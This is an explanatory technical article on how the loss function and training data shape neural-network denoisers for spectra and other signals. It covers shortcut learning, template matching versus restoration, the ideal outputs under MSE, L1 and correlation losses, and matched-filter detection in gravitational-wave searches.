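# How the training loss decides whether a neural network restores a signal or only matches known patterns

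## Restoring a signal and recognising a known pattern

Denoising means estimating a clean signal from a recording of it with random noise added. Engineers used to design the estimation rule by hand. *Denoising* (Milanfar and Delbracio, 2024) explains that the typical approach for images is now to train a neural network on pairs of clean and noisy examples. Networks also denoise one-dimensional recordings. *A Practical Noise2Noise Denoising Pipeline for High-Throughput Raman Spectroscopy* (2026) describes a network for Raman spectroscopy, which identifies a substance by how it scatters laser light. The network takes a noisy spectrum recorded in 5 milliseconds and outputs a smoother one with the peaks still in place.

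A denoiser, a network trained to remove noise, may learn to restore whatever signal a recording contains, or it may learn to output only the peaks that occurred in training and suppress the rest. These two behaviours look the same until a recording contains something that was not in the training signals. The training loss, the training signals and the optimisation procedure all affect which one the network learns.

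### The recording and the training

Let $x$ be the clean signal, a list of numbers such as the light intensity at each of 100 wavelengths. The instrument records

$$y = x + n,$$

where $n$ is the noise, random fluctuation that carries no information about the signal. In the model that Milanfar and Delbracio use (with different letters), the noise is white and Gaussian: every point receives its own independent random error, with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the strength of the signal relative to the noise. Studies compute it in different ways, some from the power of the whole signal and others from the height of a peak.

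A denoiser $F_\theta$ takes $y$ and returns an estimate of $x$. The symbol $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable numbers, its parameters. To set them, an engineer collects $M$ clean signals, adds noise to each, and searches for the $\theta$ that makes

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} L\big(F_\theta(x_i+n_i),\,x_i\big)$$

small. $L$ is the training loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is. One common choice is mean squared error (MSE), which averages the squared differences between output and target. Gradient descent does the searching: it works out in which direction a small change to each parameter would lower the loss, moves all the parameters slightly that way, and repeats this many times. Afterwards the engineer measures the error again on test data, meaning pairs that played no part in training. These usually come from the same source as the training pairs, often from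 a random split of one collection.

The loss only compares outputs with targets on the signals in the collection, so any function that produces those targets minimises the loss, whether or not it works by restoring the signal.

### Two functions that pass the same test

Suppose that every clean signal in the training collection is 100 points long and zero everywhere except for single-point peaks at positions 20, 50 and 80, with heights 1.0, 0.6 and 0.3. The noise has standard deviation $\sigma = 0.03$, a tenth of the height of the smallest peak. A new recording has the same three peaks and a fourth at position 65, with height 0.5. Its signal is unfamiliar, meaning that no signal of this kind occurred in training.

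Signal restoration means recovering everything the clean signal contained from the recording, including kinds of features that were absent from training. A crude restorer for this example keeps every point above 0.15 and sets the rest to zero. This rule relies only on the fact that the noise almost never reaches five standard deviations, not on where peaks belong, so it returns four peaks for the new recording. However, it would remove a real peak of height 0.1 along with the noise. Milanfar and Delbracio put a related property first in their description of an ideal denoiser, which must return every possible input unchanged when there is no noise.

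Template matching compares the input with stored patterns and returns the best match, or nothing. Here the stored pattern $t$ is the three-peak signal. A matcher can multiply $y$ by $t$ point by point and sum the products, a method called a matched filter. The sum is $1.0^2 + 0.6^2 + 0.3^2 = 1.45$ when the pattern is present and 0 when it is absent, give or take about 0.04 for the noise. If the sum exceeds half of 1.45, the matcher returns $t$, and otherwise it returns zeros. For the new recording the sum is again 1.45, because $t$ is zero at position 65 and the value there adds nothing to the sum. The matcher therefore returns only the three stored peaks. It can also return a peak that is missing from the input. A recording with peaks only at 20 and 50 gives a sum of 1.36, which is above the threshold, so the matcher returns all three.

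The average MSE of these rules, with the untouched recording for comparison, works out as follows.

| Rule | Signals like those in training | Signal with the extra peak |
|---|---|---|
| Return the recording unchanged | 0.0009 | 0.0009 |
| Restorer | 0.000027 | 0.000036 |
| Template matcher | 0 | 0.0025 |

On signals like those in training, the matcher is perfect, while the restorer lets through the noise on the three peaks. Anyone choosing by test error would therefore choose the matcher. But when the signal has the extra peak, the matcher's error is about 70 times the restorer's and nearly three times that of the unprocessed recording.

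The matcher scores perfectly partly because the example is simple. If the heights varied between recordings, a matcher would have to read them off at positions 20, 50 and 80. It would then score 0.000027, the same as the restorer, so the test would still not distinguish them.

Trained networks sometimes behave like the matcher. *Revisiting the Generalization Problem of Low-level Vision Models* (Hu, You and colleagues, 2025) trained a small convolutional network on 10,000 noisy segments of a single cosine curve that completes one period over its range. When the network was then given a noisy cosine with eight periods over the same range, its output resembled the slow training curve. A second network of the same design, trained on the fast cosine, followed the new curves it received. Matching was easier here than it would be for many real denoisers because each input point came with its horizontal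 coordinate, so a network could compute the training curve from the coordinates and ignore the recorded values.

### Shortcut learning

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term "shortcut learning" for failures that researchers had previously discussed under several names, including dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect. It defines a shortcut as a rule that succeeds on test data from the same process as the training data ("independent and identically distributed", or i.i.d.) but fails on test data that differ systematically from the training data ("out of distribution", or o.o.d.).

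Their own demonstration uses pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A plain three-layer network learns to sort new pictures of this kind very well. When the shapes move to other corners, it does no better than guessing, because it has learned the locations. At least three rules would have sorted the original pictures: by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. An i.i.d. test, which uses new pictures from the same distribution, cannot show which rule the network learned.

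Geirhos and colleagues order decision rules by how widely they work, and the four-peak example can illustrate each level. A function that always returns zeros fails even on the training data. A lookup table that pairs each noisy training recording with its clean original works on the training data but fails on any new recording, which is ordinary overfitting. The template matcher works on new recordings from the same source but fails on the one with a peak at 65, while the restorer works on both.

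The last of these is the right answer only because somebody intended it. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder", and in the cosine experiment, whether the slow-cosine network succeeds depends on what it was meant to do. Hu and colleagues want networks that cope with unfamiliar noise, and the shortcut that worries them is memorising the training noise. By that standard, the slow-cosine network succeeds. When they replaced the training noise (mean 0, standard deviation 1) with noise of mean 10 and standard deviation 5, its mean squared error was only 0.35, against 49.8 for the network trained on the fast cosine. Someone who wanted a network that copes with unfamiliar signals would judge the slow-cosine network a complete failure.

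Most of the cases in the 2020 paper are classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, whereas a denoiser returns a hundred numbers. The definition still applies to a denoiser because it refers only to a rule connecting inputs with outputs and to two kinds of test. Later work has extended it beyond classification. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) applies it to robots that act on an irrelevant visual cue instead of the spoken or written instruction. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka, 2026) states it for any predictor whose output is a real number and includes an experiment that illustrates it clearly.

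Tanaka and colleagues trained a model to predict how likely one optimisation algorithm is to beat another on a given problem, using summary features of the problem. On ordinary test problems the model reached an $R^2$ of 0.85, where 1 would mean perfect prediction. They then stretched and squeezed the problems' values while keeping their order. Both algorithms use only the order, so the correct predictions did not change, but the model's $R^2$ fell to 0.23. A second model, restricted to features that the stretching does not affect, scored 0.45 on both sets, so testing on ordinary problems alone would have made it look much worse than the first.

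Their formal definition splits the input into a core part and a spurious part. During training, the spurious part carries information about the target that the core part lacks, but it carries none when the network is in use. For a single point of the four-peak recording, the core part would be the recorded value and the spurious part would be the position, which during training determines whether a peak is there. The example fits the definition imperfectly because the new recording still has its peaks at 20, 50 and 80, so position remains partly informative.

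*Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) describes a closer parallel, a graph-searching task in which the shortcut relies on "relevant features used in the wrong way". Similarly, the familiar peaks are real parts of the signal, but the matcher wrongly treats them as the whole signal. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that the field has no unified formal definition of a shortcut. For denoisers, the behavioural definition from 2020 seems the most useful. It defines a shortcut as a rule that scores well on data like the training data but fails where the intended rule would still work.

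A network's design can rule out some shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same filters at every position, could not have sorted stars from moons by location. By the same reasoning, a convolutional denoiser whose output at each point depends on only a few neighbouring points cannot tell position 65 from position 50. If its window is wide enough to include the other peaks, however, it can use the distances between them to match the three-peak template again.

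### When recognition is the right goal

Template matching is a fault only when someone needs signals that the templates don't cover. Gravitational-wave astronomers use it deliberately. Their detectors record tiny distortions of space, and general relativity predicts in detail what a merger of two black holes or neutron stars should look like in the recording. The standard merger searches therefore compare the data with modelled waveforms, a method called matched filtering. *All-sky search for short gravitational-wave bursts* (Abac, Abouelfettouh and colleagues, 2025) notes that the LIGO, Virgo and KAGRA collaborations identified 90 likely events in their first three observing runs, and that every signal they detected had the form expected of a merger.

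A search with merger templates looks only for mergers, whatever else the data contain, so astronomers also search without templates. Abac and colleagues explain that current template banks may miss some mergers, such as those with very high masses or strongly elongated orbits. Other sources, like collapsing stars, produce waves whose shape depends on physics that nobody fully understands. Their search looks for excess energy that is consistent between the two LIGO sites, at Hanford and Livingston. In the first eight months of the fourth observing run, it detected many of the mergers that other searches had already reported and nothing else statistically significant.

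Signals are harder to separate from noise without a template of their expected shape, so Abac and colleagues had to discard stretches of mediocre data that the merger searches keep. Blip glitches caused the most trouble. These short bursts of noise resemble many of the signals the team was looking for and occurred about once an hour at each site. The team used trained classifiers to sort candidates from glitches and took care not to reintroduce templates. For the decision-tree classifier, the example signals were generic bursts of random noise covering a wide range of durations and frequencies, and the inputs were summary features that do not depend directly on a signal's expected shape.

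Whether to restore a signal or match it to a known pattern depends on how much the searcher already knows about it. *In Search of the Gravitational Wave of Fast X-Ray Transient* (2026) looks for gravitational waves that accompany certain brief X-ray flashes of uncertain origin. It uses a template-free method because even a large template bank would limit the search to a few kinds of source.

Chemists face the same choice with spectra. Recognition is enough to confirm that a drum contains the solvent on its label, and it may even help that a matcher ignores everything else. A chemist looking for an unexpected contaminant needs a denoiser that restores the signal, and a test that can show whether it does. *Simulation-Driven Deep Learning Framework for Raman Spectral Denoising Under Fluorescence-Dominant Conditions* (2025) reports overall error and also compares the peaks in the denoised and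 clean spectra at several sensitivity settings, so that weak peaks count as well as strong ones. The 1,000 test spectra draw on a pool of 1,000 pure Raman signals. If the network trained on that same pool, the comparison can detect lost weak peaks but doesn't test how the network handles substances absent from its training data.

A peak suppressed by a network that only matches known patterns is still in the original recording. In the four-peak example, subtracting the network's output from the recording leaves a spike of about 0.5 at position 65, nearly 17 times the noise's standard deviation. Milanfar and Delbracio describe anomaly detectors for images that test whether what the denoiser removed looks like noise. A laboratory that stores only the denoised spectra cannot run this check.

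## What each reconstruction loss rewards

When the noise is strong, several clean signals could have produced the same recording. A denoiser still returns a single output, and the training loss determines which output counts as best. The best output keeps a trace of a doubtful peak under one common loss but omits the peak under another.

### The mean, the median and the most probable value

Training minimises the loss averaged over pairs of a recording $y$ and a clean signal $x$. As Lehtinen, Munkberg and colleagues point out in *Noise2Noise* (2018), one can take this average in two steps:

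$$\mathbb{E}_{y}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\mid y}\big[L(F_\theta(y),\,x)\big].$$

The inner average runs over the clean signals that could have produced one particular recording. A sufficiently flexible network can minimise this average for each recording separately. MSE and the L1 loss, which averages absolute differences, also treat each point of the signal separately. The problem at each point is therefore to find the single output $a$ that has the lowest expected loss against the unknown clean value $X$, given the recording.

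For MSE, the expected loss is $\mathbb{E}[(a-X)^2]$, where $a$ is the network's output and $X$ is the unknown true value. Its derivative is $2(a-\mathbb{E}[X])$, which is zero when $a$ is the mean of the possible values. For L1, a small increase in $a$ raises the error against every possible value below $a$ and reduces it against every value above. The derivative is therefore $P(X<a)-P(X>a)$, and the loss is lowest when the two probabilities are equal, which happens at the median. A loss that is 0 when $a=X$ and 1 otherwise has expected value $1-P(X=a)$, so the best output is the most probable value, the mode.

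Suppose the clean height at some point has a 40% chance of being 0, a 30% chance of being 0.5 and a 30% chance of being 1. The mean is 0.45, the median is 0.5 and the most probable value is 0.

| Output | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error | Probability of not hitting exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | **0.1725** | 0.36 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.175 | **0.35** | 0.7 |
| 0 | 0.375 | 0.45 | **0.6** |

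Each output wins under one loss only. The MSE answer, 0.45, is a height that the clean signal never has.

Gradient descent cannot use the exact-hit loss directly, because a small change in the output almost never changes the number of hits. Lehtinen and colleagues approximate it with $(|a-x|+\epsilon)^\gamma$, lowering $\gamma$ from 2 to 0 during training. Their appendix shows that this finds a point usually close to the mode, but not exactly at it. *What's in a Prior?* (Fang, Buchanan and Sulam, 2023) uses a loss equivalent to $1-\exp(-d^2/\gamma^2)$, where $d$ is the distance between the whole output and the whole clean signal. As this $\gamma$ shrinks, only near-perfect outputs lower the loss, and Fang and colleagues prove that the output that minimizes the loss becomes the most probable clean signal.

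Their proof assumes that the signal is bounded and has a continuous density. Results of this kind need some conditions, because *Maximum a Posteriori Estimators as a Limit of Bayes Estimators* (2016) constructs a distribution whose density has its single highest point at 0, but the best answers under increasingly strict hit-or-miss losses never approach 0.

Fang and colleagues also checked the three cases on trained networks. They drew clean values from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero, and added Gaussian noise. Networks trained with MSE learned the mean, and those trained with L1 learned the median. The network trained with the new loss came close to the correct rule for the mode, the most probable clean value. In this setting, that rule moves each recorded value towards zero by 1 and returns zero for any value within 1 of zero, so it erases every weak signal.

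### Doubtful peaks

Suppose a peak of height 1 is either present or absent, and the probability that it is present, given the recording, is 0.3. An ideal network trained with MSE returns the mean, 0.3, which is a faint peak. The expected absolute error of an output $a$ between 0 and 1 is $0.7a+0.3(1-a)=0.3+0.4a$, which is smallest at $a=0$, so an ideal network trained with L1 returns 0. It removes every such peak with a probability below one half and returns every one above one half at full height.

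Absolute error can favour an answer near zero even over the true mean. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) simulates forecasts of a volatile asset price. A statistician who knew the process and always forecast the true mean had an average absolute error of 0.97, while a pessimist who forecast 0.05 every day had a slightly lower error of 0.96. The statistician's average squared error was lower, at 5.07 against the pessimist's 7.61.

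The probability of 0.3 depends partly on the recording and partly on the training signals. Suppose that 5.5% of the training signals have a peak of height 1 at this position, that the rest are zero there, and that the noise has standard deviation 0.5. If the recording reads exactly 1.0 and its other points carry no information about the peak, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(\text{peak})}{P(\text{no peak})}=\frac{0.055}{0.945}\times\exp\!\left(\frac{1.0-0.5}{0.5^2}\right)\approx 0.43,$$

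which is a probability of 0.30. So the L1 answer is zero even though the recorded value is exactly what the peak would produce without noise. The recorded value would have to exceed about 1.21 before the L1 answer became 1. If half the training signals had the peak, 0.5 would be enough.

L1 can erase a peak that certainly exists if the peak's position is uncertain. If a peak of height 1 lies at position 64, 65 or 66 with equal probability, the median at each of the three points is 0, so the L1 output is flat. The MSE output is one third at all three points, which preserves the peak's area but makes it lower and broader. *Beyond MMSE* (2026) describes the same effect in images, where denoisers trained with squared error are well known to oversmooth. A loss that rewards only an exact match to the whole signal avoids the blur by choosing one of the three positions, but the choice is wrong two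 times in three.

These differences matter mainly for features close in size to the noise. Milanfar and Delbracio note that the mean and the most probable value tend to coincide when the noise is small, or when the possible values form a single symmetric hump. In the four-peak example, the noise was a tenth of the height of the smallest familiar peak, so all three losses would have nearly the same ideal output if the training signals varied in which peaks they contained.

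### Training on noisy targets

The ideal MSE output depends on the targets only through their mean. Lehtinen and colleagues used this to train denoisers without any clean signals, a method they call Noise2Noise. Each training pair is two noisy recordings of the same signal, one used as the input and the other as the target. If the noise in the target averages to zero and is independent of the noise in the input, the mean of the possible targets equals the mean of the possible clean signals, so the ideal output is the same as with clean targets.

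Training on noisy targets worked almost as well as training on clean ones for photographs with added Gaussian noise. Averaged over three test sets, a network trained on clean targets reached a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 31.63 decibels, and one trained on noisy targets reached 31.61. With noisy targets, the training loss did not fall, because no network can predict the random noise in them, so it cannot be used to judge progress.

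Other kinds of corruption need other losses. When Lehtinen and colleagues covered photographs with random text, the average colour of a pixel shifted towards the average colour of the text, so MSE gave the wrong answer. L1 worked because most pixels kept their original colour, which left the median correct. When they replaced pixels with random colours, L1 worked until about half the pixels were random. Their approximation to the exact-hit loss showed little bias even at 90%, because the true colour was still the most common value.

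With noisy targets, L1 loss gives the median of the noisy values and an exact-hit loss gives their mode, which can differ from the median and mode of the clean values. *Self-Supervised Learning from Noisy and Incomplete Data* (2026) points out that the most probable target matches the clean value only if the input recording almost determines the clean signal, and that a similar condition applies to L1. For the doubtful peak, the L1 answer was 0 with clean targets. When the targets carry Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.5, their median is about 0.24, so the ideal network returns a faint peak.

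### Why squared error favours tall peaks

So far we have assumed that the network can find the best answer at every point. Real networks have limited size and training time, so some errors remain, and the loss determines how much each one counts. Missing a peak of height 1.0 adds $1.0^2=1$ to the sum of squared errors, while missing one of height 0.3 adds 0.09, so the tall peak counts about eleven times as much. Under L1 it counts about 3.3 times as much.

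In the 100-point example, removing the 0.3 peak raises the MSE by 0.0009, which is also the MSE of the unprocessed recording. A function that removes all the noise and the smallest peak therefore scores the same as one that returns the recording unchanged.

Some users want the emphasis on large features. *Denoising medium resolution stellar spectra with neural networks* (2024) uses the root of the mean squared error as its loss, partly because it is sensitive to large errors, which the astronomers expected at the centres of the deepest absorption lines. They had found mean absolute error too insensitive at strong lines. Taking the root separately for each spectrum can also change the ideal output. If only one peak is uncertain, the root is proportional to the absolute error at that peak, so the best output there is the median of the possible values instead of the mean.

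Raising errors to a power higher than two puts more emphasis on tall peaks. Young, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *OASIS*, built networks that denoise spectra, remove the slowly varying background (the baseline) and measure the peaks. For peak heights and widths, they tried cubing the error and raising it to the fourth power, because they hypothesised that MSE penalises small errors enough to cause overfitting. With fourth powers, a peak of height 1.0 counts 123 times as much as one of height 0.3. The ideal output for the doubtful peak also rises from 0.3 to 0.43, because the loss penalises very large errors so heavily that the best answer moves towards the midpoint between 0 and 1.

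### Correlation losses

A correlation loss compares the shape of the output with the shape of the target. One common version uses cosine similarity,

$$\cos(\hat{x},x)=\frac{\sum_i \hat{x}_i x_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i \hat{x}_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i x_i^2}},$$

which is 1 when the output $\hat{x}$ is a positive multiple of the clean signal $x$. Training minimises its negative. Nakagawa, Sanada and colleagues (2023), in *Denoising Cosine Similarity*, note that speech denoisers often use this loss where image denoisers use MSE.

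In the four-peak example, the squared heights of the clean signal add up to $1.45+0.5^2=1.70$. An output with only the three familiar peaks has a cosine similarity of

$$\frac{1.45}{\sqrt{1.45}\sqrt{1.70}}=\sqrt{\frac{1.45}{1.70}}\approx 0.92$$

with the truth. Subtracting each signal's average first, as the usual correlation coefficient does, also gives 0.92. For the three-peak signal, leaving out the 0.3 peak gives $\sqrt{1.36/1.45}\approx 0.97$. In general, omitting a peak and reproducing the rest perfectly leaves a similarity of $\sqrt{1-s}$, where $s$ is the peak's share of the summed squares. Correlation losses therefore favour tall peaks for the same reason as MSE, and a score of 0.97 can hide the loss of an entire peak.

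Speech researchers often express the same quantity in decibels as the scale-invariant signal-to-distortion ratio (SI-SDR). Le Roux, Wisdom and colleagues (2018), in *SDR*, define it by scaling the clean signal to fit the output as closely as possible and comparing the scaled signal's power with the power of the difference between the two. *Fundamentals of Data-Driven Approaches to Acoustic Signal Detection, Filtering, and Transformation* (2025) explains that training for a high SI-SDR is equivalent to maximising the correlation between output and clean signal. The omissions look more serious in decibels, with the output scoring 7.6 dB without the unfamiliar peak and 11.8 dB without the 0.3 peak.

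Multiplying the output by any positive number leaves the cosine unchanged, because the number appears in both the numerator and the denominator. The loss therefore has zero slope in the direction of a larger or smaller output, so gradient descent does not correct the size. If a perfect output is multiplied by 0.01, every peak shrinks to a hundredth of its clean height, but the loss stays the same. Ignoring scale makes sense for speech because, as *On Loss Functions for Supervised Monaural Time-Domain Speech Enhancement* (2019) notes, speech quality and intelligibility depend little on it. In a spectrum, though, the height of a peak often measures how much of a substance is present.

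Whether this can be repaired depends on what the correlation is computed over. *REAL* (2026) proves that a correlation computed once over a whole data set of single numbers is highest for the conditional mean, up to one positive scale factor and one constant shift. One or two known reference samples could then restore the units. When training computes the cosine separately for each signal, the scale factor can differ between recordings, so calibrating on one recording does not fix another. The cosine is also undefined for a blank recording, because the clean signal is zero, so the loss cannot train the network to output zero.

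A cosine loss computed signal by signal also changes the ideal shape of the output, which becomes proportional to the average of the possible clean signals after each is scaled to unit length. If a peak of height 1 is certain and a second peak of the same height has probability 0.3, the best output makes the second peak 0.23 times as tall as the first, compared with 0.3 times under MSE.

De Waele, Dembczyński and colleagues (2026), in *On objective mismatch in molecular retrieval from tandem mass spectrometry*, prove a matching result for outputs that contain only zeros and ones. Their task is to predict which chemical substructures a molecule contains. In a five-entry example, the possible answers are 11000, 10100, 10010 and 11001, with probabilities 0.05, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.40. The most probable answer is therefore 11001. Choosing the likelier value of each entry separately gives 10000, which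 leaves out every uncertain substructure. Maximising the expected cosine similarity gives 11111, which includes them all. Neither 10000 nor 11111 is one of the possible answers.

MSE does fix the scale, but its ideal output can be too small. Le Roux and colleagues consider a recording in which unrelated signal and noise have equal power. Halving the recording's amplitude improves the ordinary signal-to-noise ratio by 3 decibels, although it removes no noise relative to the signal. The faint peak of 0.3 reflects the same trade-off between shrinking the signal and reducing the noise. Le Roux and colleagues propose a variant of the ratio that penalises shrinking, but it is too lenient towards outputs that are too large. Where both errors matter, they suggest using the lower of the ordinary ratio and the variant.

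### Weights and slope terms that protect weak features

One way to protect weak peaks is to multiply the error by a weight $w$ wherever the clean signal has a peak. Because the weight depends on the unknown clean value, it changes the ideal output. Gneiting shows that the best answer under weighted squared error is

$$a=\frac{\mathbb{E}[w(X)\,X]}{\mathbb{E}[w(X)]},$$

and that weighted L1 gives the median after the same reweighting of the probabilities. With a weight of 10 on peaks and 1 elsewhere, the doubtful peak rises from 0.3 to $3/(3+0.7)\approx 0.81$ under MSE. Under L1 it goes from absent to full height.

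The weight does this by making peaks seem more common than they are. A peak with a probability of 0.1 has a reweighted probability of $1/(1+0.9)\approx 0.53$, so the ideal L1 output contains it at full height. Nine times in ten, that peak is a hallucination, meaning that the recorded signal did not contain it.

Weights that depend only on the recording don't change the ideal output, because they multiply the loss of every possible answer by the same factor. They only affect which recordings a network with limited capacity handles best. Young and colleagues weighted their denoiser's MSE by noise level, from 1 for the noisiest spectra to 100 for the cleanest. A network can largely infer the noise level from the recording, so these weights should barely affect the ideal output. With them, the test MSE fell from $1.32\times10^{-4}$ to $1.19\times10^{-4}$. In one demonstration the denoiser still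 lost two peaks about as weak as the noise, which the team took as a sign that it was unlikely to mistake noise for peaks.

Monir, Magron and Serizel (2025), in *Frequency-Weighted Training Losses for Phoneme-Level DNN-based Speech Enhancement*, add frequency weights to SI-SDR because the unweighted loss may sacrifice the brief, weak sounds that distinguish consonants. Some weights favour frequencies where speech is strong, and others favour those where noise dominates. They found that giving a frequency more weight did not consistently improve its reconstruction.

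Another common addition to the sum of squared errors is the term $\lambda\sum_i(\Delta\hat{x}_i-\Delta x_i)^2$, which compares slopes, where $\Delta$ is the difference between neighbouring points. The total is still a squared distance between output and target, measured differently. *Minimax Estimation of Discrete Distributions under $\ell_1$ Loss* (2014) states that for Bregman divergences, a broad family of losses that includes such distances, the output with the lowest expected loss is always the conditional mean. The doubtful peak therefore stays at 0.3, and the same holds for squared differences in curvature.

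The slope term changes how heavily the loss weights different errors. Missing the single-point peak of height 0.3 adds 0.09 to the loss without the term and 0.27 with $\lambda=1$, since the slope is wrong on both sides. A constant offset of 0.03 across all 100 points adds 0.09 either way. This difference pushes a limited network towards getting narrow features right. But the loss from leaving all the noise in the output also rises from 0.09 to about 0.27, so the slope term doesn't increase the weight of the missing peak relative to leftover noise.

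Penalizing absolute slope differences does change the best output. For an isolated doubtful peak between known neighbours, the penalty adds $2\lambda|a-X|$ to the squared error, which lowers the best output from $0.3$ to $0.3-0.4\lambda$. At $\lambda=0.75$ or more the peak disappears, even though such a penalty is often added to keep edges sharp.

A smoothness penalty, by contrast, depends only on the output. Young and colleagues penalised the absolute slopes of the estimated baseline, $\alpha\sum_i|\hat{x}_{i+1}-\hat{x}_i|$, to stop it from oscillating beneath the peaks. A baseline should be smooth, so the penalty suits it. In a denoiser, it would lower every isolated single-point peak by $\alpha$, or to zero if the peak's conditional mean $m$ is smaller than $\alpha$. This follows from minimising $(a-m)^2+2\alpha a$ over the output height $a\geq 0$, which gives $a=m-\alpha$ when $m\geq\alpha$.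 With $\alpha=0.1$, the peaks of 1.0, 0.6 and 0.3 shrink to 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, so the smallest loses a third of its height and the tallest a tenth.

Their second penalty sums the square roots of the absolute curvature, which suppresses small wiggles more strongly than large bends. For an isolated peak, this penalty grows with the square root of the height, so per unit of height it is about three times as large for a peak of 0.1 as for a peak of 1.0. The team turned off both penalties within three points of any abrupt jump in the baseline and multiplied the MSE there by six, because the smoothing would otherwise have blurred the jump.

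### Recordings unlike the training data

All these ideal outputs are averages over the training distribution, so they describe what the best possible network returns only for recordings that could plausibly have come from that distribution. A change in the noise alone can put a recording outside it. *Beyond MMSE* notes that a learned denoiser is reliable only when the noise in its input has the same statistics as the noise in training.

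An unfamiliar peak puts the recording much further outside the training distribution. In the four-peak example, every training signal is zero at position 65 and the noise has standard deviation 0.03. The probability density of a recorded value of 0.5 there is about $10^{-60}$ times that of a value near zero, so no such recording will occur in training. We can still calculate the ideal MSE output for it, and that output can be a template match. But the training loss would be the same to any measurable precision whether the network restored the peak, halved it or removed it.

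## Training for detection or classification

Some users of a recording need a decision, such as whether a scan shows a nodule or whether two black holes have merged, instead of a clean signal. A network trained to make that decision doesn't have to reproduce the signal, so its loss rewards it only for using the parts of the recording that help it decide. Engineers also train denoisers this way, by passing the denoised signal to a detector and penalising the denoiser for the detector's mistakes.

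### The best detector for a known pattern

Suppose that a recording $y$ contains either noise alone or a known pattern $s$ plus noise, and that the noise is white and Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$. The likelihood ratio measures how much better the pattern explains the recording than noise alone does. The probability density of $y$ is proportional to $\exp(-|y-s|^2/2\sigma^2)$ if the pattern is present and to $\exp(-|y|^2/2\sigma^2)$ if it is absent, where $|y|^2$ is the sum of the squared values. The logarithm of the ratio is therefore

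$$\frac{|y|^2-|y-s|^2}{2\sigma^2}=\frac{s\cdot y}{\sigma^2}-\frac{|s|^2}{2\sigma^2},$$

where $s\cdot y$ is the matched filter's sum and the last term is a constant. By a classical result on which Yan, Avagyan and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Approach to Matched Filtering using Neural Networks*, build, comparing the likelihood ratio with a threshold misses the fewest signals for any given rate of false alarms. So no detector can beat a matched filter at this task.

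In the four-peak example, $s$ is the familiar three-peak pattern and $|s|^2=1.45$. The matcher's threshold is half of this, 0.725, where the log ratio is zero and both explanations are equally likely. This detector would almost never be wrong at the earlier noise level of 0.03, so here the noise has standard deviation 0.5, which is as large as the unfamiliar peak. The table shows the scores when the noise happens to be zero at every point. The probabilities assume that half of all recordings contain the pattern.

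| Peaks in the recording | $s\cdot y$ | Log likelihood ratio | Probability of the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three familiar peaks | 1.45 | 2.9 | 0.95 |
| The same three and a peak of 0.5 at position 65 | 1.45 | 2.9 | 0.95 |
| The familiar peaks at 20 and 50 only | 1.36 | 2.54 | 0.93 |
| One peak of height 1.45 at position 20 | 1.45 | 2.9 | 0.95 |
| Only the peak at position 65 | 0 | −2.9 | 0.05 |

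As before, the unfamiliar peak does not change the score. The detector also cannot tell the three-peak pattern from a single tall peak at position 20, because it reduces the hundred recorded values to one number.

A network can learn this rule from labelled recordings. Cross-entropy, the standard loss for such decisions, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct answer. If a fraction $q$ of the recordings that look like $y$ contain the pattern, and the network gives probability $p$ to the pattern being present, the expected loss is $-q\log p-(1-q)\log(1-p)$, which is lowest at $p=q$. With equal numbers of recordings in the two classes, $q$ depends only on the likelihood ratio. Yan and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of losses, the ideal output also depends only on the likelihood ratio and always rises with it.

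A detection loss therefore does not reward the network for representing the peak at position 65, and even discourages it, because any weight on that point adds noise to the score. A standard measure of detection is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a random recording with the pattern scores higher than a random one without it. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection. In this example, the matched filter has an AUC of 0.956. A filter that also includes a peak of 0.5 at position 65 has an AUC of only 0.942 on the three-peak pattern.

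More varied training signals would not change this. Suppose half the training recordings in each class had an extra peak at position 65. A denoiser trained with MSE would have to reproduce the peak to keep the error low. The detector's output would still not depend on it, because any value at that position would be equally likely with and without the pattern, so its probability would cancel out of the ratio.

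### Matched filtering as a trainable network

Mergers differ in their masses and spins, so a search compares the recording with a bank of many templates and keeps the highest matched-filter score. Yan and colleagues write this procedure as a one-layer network. Each row of its weight matrix is one template, so multiplying the matrix by the recording gives every score at once, and a final step takes the maximum. They also build a deeper version that uses simple units to compute the maximum in stages. Before any training, both networks give exactly the same answers as the template bank.

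Further training can help because the highest score is not the best statistic when several patterns are possible. For example, one pattern might have a peak of height 1 at the first of two points, and another might have the same peak at the second. A recording that reads 1 at both points has the same highest score as one that reads 1 and 0, but it is stronger evidence that one of the patterns is present. The likelihood ratio captures this difference because it averages the evidence over all the patterns.

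Yan and colleagues tested this on 385 hours of noise from one LIGO detector, to which they added simulated mergers of black holes with 40 to 50 times the Sun's mass. They started each network from 1,000 random templates and trained it on 2.6 million segments. For matched filtering, they drew 30 banks of 10,000 templates each and took the best result at each false-alarm rate. The shallow and deep networks both missed fewer mergers than matched filtering, and the deep one did slightly better. The advantage was significant at false-alarm rates above one in 20,000 segments. Their data had a new segment every 0.3 seconds, so that rate means a false alarm about every 100 minutes, which is too often for a discovery claim based on one detector.

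The set of recordings that the shallow network classifies as noise is always convex, meaning that if it classifies two recordings as noise, it does the same for every weighted average of them. Yan and colleagues prove that the best possible detector also has this property when the noise is white and Gaussian. With other noise, it may not. For example, a detector might need to reject both a quiet recording and an extremely loud glitch, but accept a moderately loud recording that is a weighted average of the two. The shallow network can't do this, however many templates it has, but the deep network can.

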